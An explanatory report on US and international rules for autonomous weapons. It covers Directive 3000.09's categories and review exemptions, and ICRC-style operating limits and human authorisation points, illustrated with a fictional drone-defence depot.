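# Operating limits and human authorisation for military and police AI systems

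## Weapons, police robots and the limits placed on them

Armed forces and police departments use machines that can take physical action, sometimes violent, with little human input. Military examples include missiles that home in on a target after launch, drones that circle over an area and dive when a target appears (loitering munitions), and interceptor drones that chase other drones. Police mostly operate ground robots and camera drones by remote control, though they can arm either. People who buy, command or regulate these machines have to settle which decisions the machines may make, and enforce those limits while the machines are in use.

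Drones now fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The Pentagon is reorganising around the same trend. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new four-star headquarters for drone and robotic warfare is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027.

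The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, so anyone drafting limits for a real system needs to check which version is in force. Debate over the update has mostly used the 2023 definitions. The Directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it does not cover police robots, and a different body of law governs police use of force. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic pointed out in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that in 2023 no government-wide policy covered autonomous weapons in law enforcement or border control.

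### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is one use of force against one target or target group. American doctrine divides it into six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix (identify), track, target (decide), engage and assess. The names come from the Department of Defense's joint targeting manual (2018). *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, from The Lightning Press, applies all six steps to defence against drones.

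In the depot defence, a fictional example, a battery of interceptor drones guards a supply depot. Attack drones approach at 50 metres per second, and the battery's sensors detect them 6 km away, 120 seconds before they arrive. The interceptors fly at 60 metres per second. If one launches from the depot immediately on detection and flies straight at an attacker, the two close at 110 metres per second and meet after about 55 seconds, about 3.3 km from the depot. Any time the crew or the software spends on identifying and deciding moves the meeting point closer to the depot.

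| Step | What happens at the depot | Who may do it if a person must select the target |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors pick up an object 6 km out | Machine |
| Identify | Software compares the object's size, speed and signals with those of known drones | Machine, which may propose a target |
| Track | The system follows the object and predicts its path | Machine |
| Decide | Somebody selects the object as a target | Person |
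| Engage | An interceptor launches, homes in and strikes | Machine, including the timing of the shot |
| Assess | Crew and sensors check whether the attacker came down and what else the strike damaged | Either |

The right-hand column follows the Department of Defense, which lets a machine acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the munition in. The operator must keep control of the decision to select. Whether a system meets this condition depends on what counts as selecting, which is officially defined only as identifying a target or group "for engagement". Software may label a radar track as a probable attack drone without having selected anything. Selection happens when a person or machine turns that label into a decision to strike, which on a busy screen may take one key press.

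Most strikes still take a lot of human labour. CSIS counted three to six people behind a single small attack drone in Ukraine: a pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and jamming feeds, an engineer who prepares the payload, and a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine there. It is less clear whether any weapon in the field can carry out a whole strike alone. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, describes a Russian loitering munition, the V2U, that can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator, though the claim that it is autonomous comes from Ukrainian intelligence. CSIS wrote that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy aboard a drone and that Russia has come closest, but the same paper later refers to Russia "already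 fielding fully autonomous systems".

### Three categories of weapon, and the loop

The Department of Defense sorts weapons by whether an operator selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon still counts as autonomous even though its operator can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage is done.

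The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that these definitions depend on the operator's role and hardly at all on how advanced the technology is. Old and simple machines can therefore qualify as autonomous. Israel's Harpy drone arguably met the American definition in the early 1990s because it could detect and attack enemy radars by itself.

Journalists, academics and many officers use a different vocabulary. With a human in the loop, a person approves each engagement. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves or stops the engagement. The Congressional Research Service pairs these terms with semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively. The pairing works as a first approximation, but Just Security calls it rough, and the two sets of terms differ in several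 ways.

Under the Directive, a weapon remains semi-autonomous if an operator selects a whole target group once and the weapon picks among its members. The group must be discrete, such as a particular formation of tanks, and not a general class, such as one model of tank. Just Security gives a case that the definition does not settle. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that its scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and by the time the swarm arrives the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks across the area, it is doubtful that anyone has selected those tanks, although a person approved the original target.

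Timing also complicates these definitions. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous because a person chose its target, even though nobody may be able to recall it after launch. A human on the loop may have too little time to act. Suppose the depot's interceptors launch automatically and the duty officer can call them off. If the attacker is detected at 6 km, the officer has up to 55 seconds. If a ridge hid the attacker until it was 1 km away, the interceptor would meet it in about nine seconds. The officer would still be on the loop in the everyday sense, but it is hard to see how the battery would still count as operator-supervised, since that definition requires that the operator can intervene before the damage is done.

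The phrase "human in the loop" has misled people who should know the rules. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that department policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. CSIS said he was wrong in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service interprets this to mean that a person can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling each shot.

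Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill of July 2026 that would subject intentionally lethal uses of autonomous or AI-enabled weapons to "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop". On a plain reading, the "or" means that oversight alone would be enough, so a system with a human on the loop, who only watches and can object, would comply.

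### How one weapon changes category

The categories depend on what people let a weapon do, so a change of setting or orders can move the same hardware from one category to another. Anduril, an American manufacturer, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, which would make them operator-supervised autonomous weapons. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, as with a semi-autonomous weapon. It can be hard for outsiders to tell which category a weapon falls into, as with the Turkish Kargu-2. Its manufacturer states that a human operator carries out its precision strikes. After a 2021 United Nations report on its use in Libya, where it engaged convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to its operators, some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously,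 which the manufacturer disputes.

At the depot, the only difference between a semi-autonomous battery and an autonomous one could be one line in a configuration file that sets whether a launch requires approval. A commander who knows that the battery is semi-autonomous today therefore has little assurance that it will stay that way unless something prevents changes to that line.

The classification also depends on what counts as "the weapon". CSIS argues that the categories still apply to the drone or munition, while the choice of targets is moving into software that fuses sensor feeds and assigns drones to targets. It proposes that the definition cover this software too. This is consistent with the Directive, whose test was always who selects the target. An interceptor that flies to the coordinates it receives looks semi-autonomous when examined alone. But if software chose the coordinates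 and no person did, the battery as a whole is autonomous, and the depot's commander has to set limits for the whole battery.

### What the law asks of an attacker

Whatever the weapon's category, the law of armed conflict places three basic duties on the attacker. Distinction means directing attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Precautions put both duties into practice by requiring the attacker to check the target as far as is feasible, choose means and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different. Allies agree more on these duties than on their wording. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes a formal American reservation to its definition of distinction.

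About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, partly because they doubt that such weapons can comply with distinction and proportionality. The American government replied in a 2018 white paper that automated functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Both could be true, depending on the weapon and where it is used. An interceptor raises serious questions of proportionality over a market town at noon but few over an empty field at night. The Department of Defense places the legal duty on the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon, so they need some way to make its behaviour match their judgment.

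### Operating limits and authorisation points

They have two main tools, operating limits and authorisation points. An operating limit is a bound, fixed before use, on what a system may target, or on where, when, how often or with what force it may act. At the depot, one limit might be a line on the map that no interceptor may cross. An authorisation point is a step that cannot proceed until a named person approves it. For example, the duty officer might have to approve a particular radar track as a target before an interceptor can launch. A limit, however, applies even if a person would approve an exception. If the duty officer could let an interceptor cross the line, the line would be another authorisation point rather than a limit.

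One requirement in the Directive contains a rough version of both an operating limit and human authorisation. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Limits are needed even when a sensible officer authorises each strike, because an approval covers only what the officer knew when giving it. Suppose the officer approves a genuine attack drone as a target, and the drone then turns towards a nearby town. The interceptor follows and brings it down over a row of houses. Although nobody made a bad decision, the result may still be an unintended engagement, meaning force used against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. The Directive's definition includes unacceptable collateral damage. A geographic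 limit would have turned the interceptor back, whatever the officer had approved.

Limits alone fail in a different way, because they must be written in advance in terms a machine can check, such as position, speed and time of day. Suppose a friendly reconnaissance drone comes home early with a broken identification beacon. It is inside the line, flying at 50 metres per second towards the depot, so the limits allow the battery to fire and it shoots the drone down. A duty officer who had heard about the broken beacon on the radio would have refused. Tighter limits could prevent this loss, but only by letting some real attackers through. The Department of Defense does not accept safety on those terms, because minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission, which a weapon that never fires does not do.

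The less time there is for human approval, the more control depends on limits set beforehand, and it depends on them almost entirely when a crew cannot approve each shot. The sponsors of the House bill exempted missile defence from its requirement, Axios reported, presumably because incoming missiles leave so little time for approval.

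## Which category a weapon falls into and who must approve it

Directive 3000.09 also exempts some defensive weapons that have to react quickly from approval by the Pentagon's most senior officials. The exemption depends on who selects the targets, what the weapon defends and what it attacks, so a small change to any of these can change who must approve the same hardware.

The rules may soon change. In June 2026 the White House ordered an update, due on 3 September, but no new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Secretary of Defense must tell the defence committees about any change to the Directive within 30 days and give reasons, so the Pentagon could not lawfully keep a new version from Congress for long.

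### Which weapons skip senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense set out the exceptions in a one-page flow chart in 2023. A weapon skips senior review if it is:

- a semi-autonomous weapon with no mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously
- an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends an installation with personnel, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board, against time-critical attacks or saturation attacks (so many weapons at once that they could overwhelm the defence)
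- an operator-supervised autonomous weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels on operations
- an autonomous weapon that applies only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as radio jamming

The autonomous weapons on this list may select only materiel (equipment, not people). A weapon also needs no review if an earlier senior approval covers it.

An exempt weapon skips one layer of approval, but it still goes through the ordinary buying process, legal review and testing, and it must still allow for human judgment. Officials should record why they think the exemption applies, once before development and once before fielding. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing any major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Much of the added text is clarification, including the flow chart and a working group that can tell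 a programme whether its weapon needs review.

### Who signs

Three officials must approve before formal development: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. Three must also approve before fielding, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering.

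At the development stage, the officials mostly judge the design. They check that it lets commanders and operators exercise enough judgment, that the weapon will finish its engagements within the intended time and area or else stop, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the fielding stage, they need results, including tests under realistic conditions, evidence that trained operators can use the weapon properly, and a completed legal review. The programme must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways.

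"Fielding" means putting any weapon into operational use, including a prototype. A programme therefore cannot avoid the second review by calling a weapon experimental if soldiers are using it in combat.

Outsiders can't easily tell how strict these reviews are. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the Directive or which weapons have come up for review. Reviewers must confirm that any AI in the weapon is consistent with the department's ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy, so whether AI projects follow these policies is some indirect evidence of how strict the reviews are. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 10 officials working on 10 AI weapons and tools. Four said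 their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment.

The sample is small, and it includes early-stage projects and tools for surveillance and planning. The findings do not show that a bad weapon got through senior review, but they do suggest that reviewers cannot assume programmes have dealt with these questions before submitting their paperwork. Reviewers may also get little expert help, because the Pentagon division that helps to teach staff about the guidelines had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026.

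### Running the depot battery through the chart

Suppose people work at the depot, software selects incoming drones and launches interceptors at them, and the duty officer can call off any interceptor. The battery is then an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It is exempt from senior review because it defends a staffed site against attack drones, which are materiel and leave little time to react. The exemption includes networked defence, so the interceptors could launch from a hill several kilometres from the depot.

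If the army withdrew the staff and ran the depot remotely, the same battery would need senior approval because it would no longer defend an "installation with personnel". The Pentagon presumably accepts more risk from an automatic weapon to protect lives than to protect stores. But this is hard to reconcile with the exemption for uncrewed vehicles. The battery could guard a column of driverless supply trucks on operations without review, but would need review to guard the unstaffed warehouse where they load, and there is no obvious safety reason for the difference.

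Other changes to the staffed depot's battery give different answers:

| Change | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The duty officer selects every target, and the battery has no automatic mode | No | The battery is semi-autonomous |
| The duty officer can no longer call interceptors off | Yes | The battery is no longer operator-supervised |
| Interceptors also attack the crews who launch the drones | Yes | People are not materiel |
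| Interceptors fly out to destroy parked drones before any attack begins | Probably | The exemption covers local defence against attempted attacks |
| Jammers replace the interceptors, and nobody supervises them | No | The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision |

Jamming is the most permissive case, but it can still cause harm because a jammed drone may crash with a live warhead. The exemption depends on the kind of force the weapon applies, not where the drone lands, so the depot's commander would have to manage that risk through operating limits.

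A battery with both manual and automatic modes counts as autonomous for review, so a programme manager cannot claim the semi-autonomous exemption by promising that crews will mostly use the manual mode. However, the wording refers to modes in which the makers or users *intend* the weapon to act autonomously. Just Security observes that only policy keeps some fielded weapons semi-autonomous. If that were true of the depot's battery, it could skip review because of an intention that a new commander might not share.

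The operator supervision requirement is also weakest in the situations the exemption is meant for. If 12 attack drones cross the 6 km line together and all the interceptors launch at once, the duty officer has at most 55 seconds to check 12 tracks, or less than five seconds for each. The Directive sets no minimum time for the operator to intervene, so two engineers could disagree about whether the same battery qualifies for the exemption.

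Responsibility for staying inside an exemption passes to the people who use the weapon. The combatant commanders, who run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace, must make sure that nobody uses or modifies a system outside its exempt purpose without senior approval. When the staff leave the depot, somebody on the operational side has to notice that the battery has lost its legal basis. The staff could easily leave during a war, long after the acquisition officials have moved on to other programmes.

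Weapons that skip senior review still need ordinary approvals, and officials are now under pressure not to delay or deny those approvals for counter-drone weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported on a memo of 5 November 2026 in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's hub for counter-drone work. Legal reviews continue under the memo, but an official who wants another month of checks on the depot's battery will have to record the delay. Vincent describes no similar record for approving a weapon too soon.

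### The urgent-need waiver

In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review. The officials who would conduct that review, the three under secretaries and the Vice Chairman, may each request the waiver. The general requirements for testing, legal review and human judgment still apply. The Directive does not define urgent need or limit how long a waiver can last.

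U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* now requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon, giving the rationale and estimating how long the waiver will last. The requirement also covers waivers under any successor to the Directive, so the pending update cannot end it. But the notice comes after the decision, and the section gives the committees no power to block the waiver. If the unstaffed depot received a waiver on 1 March, the committees might not hear until 31 March, when the battery could already have been in combat for weeks.

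The Secretary must also report to Congress every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. Section 1061 added legal reviews to the topics these reports must cover.

### When the approved target group scatters

The example of the tank formation that broke up before the drone swarm arrived also raises the question of who must approve the swarm. If the swarm will attack only tanks that an operator selected, it is semi-autonomous and does not need senior review. If its users intend it to search for tanks and attack any it finds, it is an autonomous weapon used for attack. No exemption applies, so it needs senior approval both before development and before fielding.

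One can argue that the operator selected the tanks themselves, and that they remain selected wherever they drive. The Directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles gives this reading some support, because it does not require certainty about which targets the missile will find. Such a missile may switch on its seeker only after launch, but it still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the seeker will find only the selected targets.

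This is hard to apply to the swarm because the drones must search such a large area. A tank driving at 30 km/h covers 10 km in the 20 minutes before the drones arrive, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, which may also contain tanks from other units. A drone that can recognise a model of tank usually cannot tell which formation a tank belongs to, so in practice it would be searching for a type of target, which the Directive does not allow a semi-autonomous weapon to do.

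On the other reading, the operator selected a formation, and the selection lapses when the formation breaks up. The swarm must then stop or go back to the operator for a new decision. Just Security leans toward this reading. It says that searching for the scattered tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even if the drones stayed within a fixed area. It also says it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would be responsible if the swarm then broke the law of armed conflict.

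The second reading seems closer to the text, but it would let an enemy defeat a semi-autonomous swarm by driving in different directions. The honest option for an army that cannot accept this weakness is to submit the swarm for review as an autonomous weapon, rather than stretch the meaning of "selected" to get the same weapon without the review.

Stationary targets cause much less difficulty. In Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, Ukraine sent small drones against airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal and identify targets with onboard cameras. Parked aircraft are unlikely to move far in the last minutes of an attack.

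Rule writers can avoid most of the argument over moving targets by tying each approval to continuous tracking. Suppose the depot's duty officer approves engaging a flight of eight attack drones, which then splits up. The battery may engage every drone its radar has tracked continuously since the approval. If two disappear behind a ridge and two drones come out the other side, the officer has to select those two again, because one could be a friendly aircraft returning home.

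### What counts as "appropriate" human judgment

Every weapon under the Directive, exempt or not, must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The American government has defended this loose wording since at least 2016, when its mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately vague, according to Just Security. A white paper of August 2018, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level of judgment depends on the context and can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

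The depot example gives this argument some support. A rule that a person must approve every shot would do little harm if one drone approached across 6 km of open ground, but it could lead to the loss of the depot if 40 arrived together. It also would not make sense to require as much human judgment over software that follows a radar track as over software that selects what to destroy.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons. Critics of the phrase itself usually say it is too vague to bind anyone. An official can call almost any arrangement appropriate, and others can't easily show that the official is wrong.

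Supporters of flexibility are right that the appropriate level of human judgment can vary from weapon to weapon, but the Pentagon can still state what it is for each one. Reviewers could record which decisions a person makes, what that person can see and how many seconds are available. Just Security lists factors that would belong in such a record, including the weapon's function, the time available to engage, the operating environment and the ways the weapon might fail. Three senior reviewers must already sign off that the controls, training and doctrine allow appropriate judgment, which is a real constraint, but exempt weapons such as the depot's battery never reach them. For those weapons, "appropriate" means roughly what the programme and the local commander take it to mean, unless somebody sets specific operating limits and authorisation points.

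Congress may soon write the phrase into law without clarifying what "appropriate" means. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft of the 2027 defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June 2026. The draft would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and that commanders can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A future defence secretary would find a statute much harder to change than a directive.

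Britain uses similar language. Its 2022 defence AI policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and the Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936 gives defence projects more detailed rules for dependable AI. The British wording is an improvement because it specifies which functions need a person's involvement, but whoever judges the context still decides how much is needed.

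### The UN talks and the American and Chinese statements

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A formal group of government experts took over the talks in 2017. The UN's New Agenda for Peace set 2026 as the target for a legally binding ban on fully autonomous weapons. Just Security attributes the failure to achieve this partly to disagreement over what a lethal autonomous weapon is.

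The experts' draft text would prohibit weapons that nobody could use in line with the law of armed conflict. For other autonomous weapons, it would require human judgment and control, with measures such as limits on target types, duration and area of operation. These measures resemble the operating limits that a depot commander would write, so the draft would affect ordinary military practice more than the phrase "killer robot ban" suggests.

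In November 2026 the Convention's members decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". This goes further than the experts' earlier task of formulating elements of one, but falls short of a mandate to negotiate a treaty. "Instrument" could mean a binding protocol or a political declaration. The United States does not support a ban, and Russia has long maintained that the existing law of war is sufficient. Because the Convention works by consensus, any one member can hold up a text.

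The two largest military powers made a looser commitment the same month. The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (quoted in Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) described the commitment as covering only major military decisions, and noted that neither side had explained how it would work.

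These versions would affect the depot quite differently. A commander who switches on the automatic battery in the morning has been "involved" in whatever it shoots down that afternoon. Under a strict reading of "always under human control", the duty officer might need to be able to stop every interceptor, or even to approve every launch. If the commitment covers only major decisions, it may not apply to the depot at all.

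## Writing the operating limits

However governments word their agreements, someone at the depot has to write down what the battery may shoot at, where and for how long. The most detailed public proposals come from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict and helps people affected by war. ICRC (2021) asked governments to limit autonomous weapons by target type, duration, area, scale of use and surroundings. The ICRC had already examined how to apply such limits in practice with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020). The ICRC's fuller paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), specifies that scale includes the number of engagements.

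An officer who selects a target can check it, but one who activates an autonomous weapon does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC concludes that the officer must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active, allowing for any reasonably foreseeable change. Nobody could do this for a weapon that roams a city for a week. Each operating limit leaves the officer fewer possible strikes to judge.

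The proposals are not yet law, although they resemble what armed forces already do. In 2021 the ICRC found that most autonomous weapons worked autonomously only for short periods and away from civilians, and that many stayed fixed in one place. Limits have to fit the place as well as the weapon. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that we can rarely tell from a military system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context and limits of use usually matter far more. If the depot's battery moves from a desert to the edge of a town, it needs new limits even though the hardware is the same.

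### Target type

The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to attack only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, military radars and missiles. Other objects become lawful targets through their use, purpose or location, and can quickly lose that status. A bus is a lawful target while it carries soldiers to the front, but not once it carries civilians again. An autonomous weapon cannot easily distinguish these cases, because it compares sensor readings with a target profile, a set of technical features such as shape, heat, speed or radio emissions.

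Military objects are also easier to recognise. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that looks for one type of enemy submarine, which a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger, with one that looks for utility trucks used by soldiers. Fleeing civilians may be driving similar trucks.

The drawback is that autonomous weapons can't be used against an enemy who travels in ordinary trucks, though weapons that a person aims still can. At the depot, a profile restricted to purpose-built attack drones would exclude small commercial quadcopters carrying grenades. The duty officer would have to select those individually, or the army would need another defence against them.

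Even a narrow profile describes a type of object, not which side it belongs to or what its crew is doing. If both armies fly the same model of drone, a profile of that model also matches friendly drones. A tank still matches its profile after its crew has begun to surrender. SIPRI concluded that technical profiles alone cannot prevent unlawful strikes, because legal protection can change quickly with a person's behaviour or an object's use.

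To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire. Wounded soldiers are protected whether they crawl, gesture or lie still. For this reason, the ICRC would ban all autonomous weapons that target people.

The draft that the UN experts discussed this summer does not restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature or ban them from targeting people. Earlier drafts included the first restriction, according to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The ICRC asked the experts to restore it and add the second, though it considered the draft strong enough to start treaty negotiations without either. For now, a commander who wants either restriction has to write it into the operating limits.

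### Area and duration

An area limit keeps a weapon within an area that somebody has checked, and a time limit switches it off before that check goes out of date. SIPRI explains that a weapon that moves further or operates for longer is generally less predictable, because it covers more ground and its surroundings have more time to change. Designers can fix a weapon in place or program a boundary into it, and users can limit each activation to a short period.

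An area limit can reduce the number of chances the battery has to intercept an attacker before it gets too close to the depot. An interceptor launched immediately on detection meets the attacker 3.3 km out. If it misses and the battery immediately launches another, the second meets the attacker at 1.8 km and a third at 1.0 km, because each interceptor covers 60/110 of the remaining distance before they meet. Suppose any interception closer than 800 metres comes too late to protect the depot. The battery then has three chances. If a line on the map stops interceptors 2 km out, the meeting points are 2.0 and 1.1 km, so it has two chances. With the line at 1 km, it has one.

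The line is only as reliable as the interceptor's estimate of its own position, which an enemy can corrupt with false satellite signals. The interceptor also needs room to turn, so the software has to start the turn before the interceptor reaches the line. Even if the interceptor stays inside the line, pieces of an attack drone that breaks up at 1.9 km could glide well past 2 km, so the limit should cover where they may land.

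Time limits often fail because people start counting at the wrong moment. If the duty officer activates the battery for 20 minutes based on a two-hour-old camera image of the road, the information is already out of date when the 20 minutes begin. Crews may also keep renewing a short limit without checking anything, so the battery stays active for much longer than the limit allows for.

### Finish, stop or ask

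The Department of Defense requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the intended time and area, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints", or else stop or ask for human input. The rule can therefore cover limits on weather or nearby traffic, but it does not require commanders to state their intentions in numbers. Engineers need figures such as a distance and a number of seconds, because they cannot build a weapon that stops when its commander would have wanted it to.

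Suppose each interceptor may fly for 90 seconds. One is chasing an attack drone that has turned away, and at 85 seconds it clearly will not catch the drone before the limit. It can request more time if the radio works and the duty officer is free to answer. Otherwise it has to end the engagement, and the crew must have decided beforehand how it will do that. An interceptor that simply cuts its motor will fall, with any explosive it carries, on whatever is below.

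SIPRI lists stopping, self-destructing and returning to a set area as possible automatic responses when a weapon leaves its boundaries or malfunctions. Where people cannot effectively supervise a weapon and step in, the ICRC would require a mechanism that destroys or neutralises it. For the depot, the safest choice is probably to disarm the interceptor and send it to an empty field. The attacker may escape and come back, but that risk is acceptable under the Directive's rule.

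### Number of engagements

A cap on engagements stops an error from repeating indefinitely, though it does not make any single strike safer. Suppose a software update causes the battery to mistake one model of friendly supply drone for an attacker, and one of these drones lands every ten minutes. Without a cap, the battery could shoot down six in an hour. If it must stop after two launches until the duty officer has confirmed what it hit, the army loses at most two.

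The ICRC also connects the number of strikes to proportionality, which an officer cannot judge for an open-ended series of strikes at unknown places. The Convention on Cluster Munitions already contains a similar cap. It exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition is designed to engage a single target object and can destroy and deactivate itself.

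Caps are most dangerous in a mass attack. If the battery may engage 12 targets and 40 drones arrive, it cannot engage the other 28 unless somebody raises the limit in time. An enemy who suspects a cap could use it up by sending a dozen cheap decoys first. The depot could reduce this risk by limiting launches per object as well as in total, and by restarting the count whenever the officer confirms that the last targets were hostile. But the officer may not have time to confirm this during a large attack.

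### Force

A limit on force restricts the damage from each strike, usually by limiting the type and number of munitions. SIPRI expects users to know both before an attack, since otherwise they cannot estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Near the public road, the depot might use interceptors that ram their targets, and save those with explosive charges for open ground. Ramming is more likely to leave a damaged attacker flying, and a second attempt would use up another interceptor and one of the battery's few chances.

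This limit covers only the force that the battery adds. The attack drone carries its own warhead, which may explode on the ground wherever the drone falls. An interception that uses very little force over a row of houses can therefore do more harm than one that uses a lot of force over a field, so the crew needs to set the force and area limits together.

### Surroundings

The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. This condition is easiest to meet on the high seas, away from shipping lanes and fishing grounds, or inside a fenced military compound. Armed forces can also declare exclusion zones, close roads and broadcast warnings.

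For many missions this is the most restrictive limit, because it rules out most towns, where a lot of modern fighting happens. If a public road runs 1 km from the depot, the commander has to close the road, move the boundary or leave the battery off. Using the weapon while civilian traffic can still enter the area may be illegal. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon activated against troop carriers where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, and calls this an indiscriminate attack, which the law of armed conflict forbids.

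A weapon can check speed or position for itself, but it usually cannot check that no civilians are present. Somebody has to establish that, and it may stop being true a minute later. Landmines are the main example of the danger. Armies tried to keep civilians away from them with fences and signs, but SIPRI judged that these measures had failed to reduce the risk, and in 1997 governments agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. A mine stays armed when a family returns to its farm, but the depot's battery can be switched off, so a limit on surroundings can require somebody to keep checking for civilians and switch the battery off if any appear.

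### Turning an instruction into a test

A commander might tell the crew to shoot down attack drones near the depot and be careful about civilians. People can follow such an instruction, but software cannot check "near" or "careful". To make the instruction testable, the writer must choose something the battery can measure or a person can confirm, set a threshold, and decide how old the information may be. The numbers below are invented for the depot example.

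| Instruction | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Attack drones only | For 10 seconds, radar has tracked the object flying at 40 to 70 metres per second, within 15 degrees of a course to the depot, with no friendly identification signal |
| Near the depot | The predicted meeting point and the likely fall of wreckage are both inside the marked area |
| Only during attacks | The duty officer declared an alert less than 20 minutes ago |
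| Don't overreact | The battery has launched fewer than two interceptors at this object and fewer than 12 since the officer last confirmed its targets |
| Use no more force than necessary | If the meeting point is within 500 metres of the road, the interceptor carries no explosive charge |
| Only when the area is clear | A guard confirmed within the last 10 minutes that the road is closed and empty |

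If any reading is missing or too old, the condition counts as failed and the battery does not launch. A tester can now simulate an object flying at 39 metres per second and check that the battery refrains from launching, which nobody could do with the wording "attack drones only".

Each condition also has a drawback. Ten seconds of tracking lets the attacker fly another 500 metres, which moves the first meeting point from 3.3 km to 3.0 km. A more serious problem is that an enemy who learns the thresholds can exploit them by flying at 35 metres per second. Widening the speed range would prevent this, but more harmless aircraft would then fall within it.

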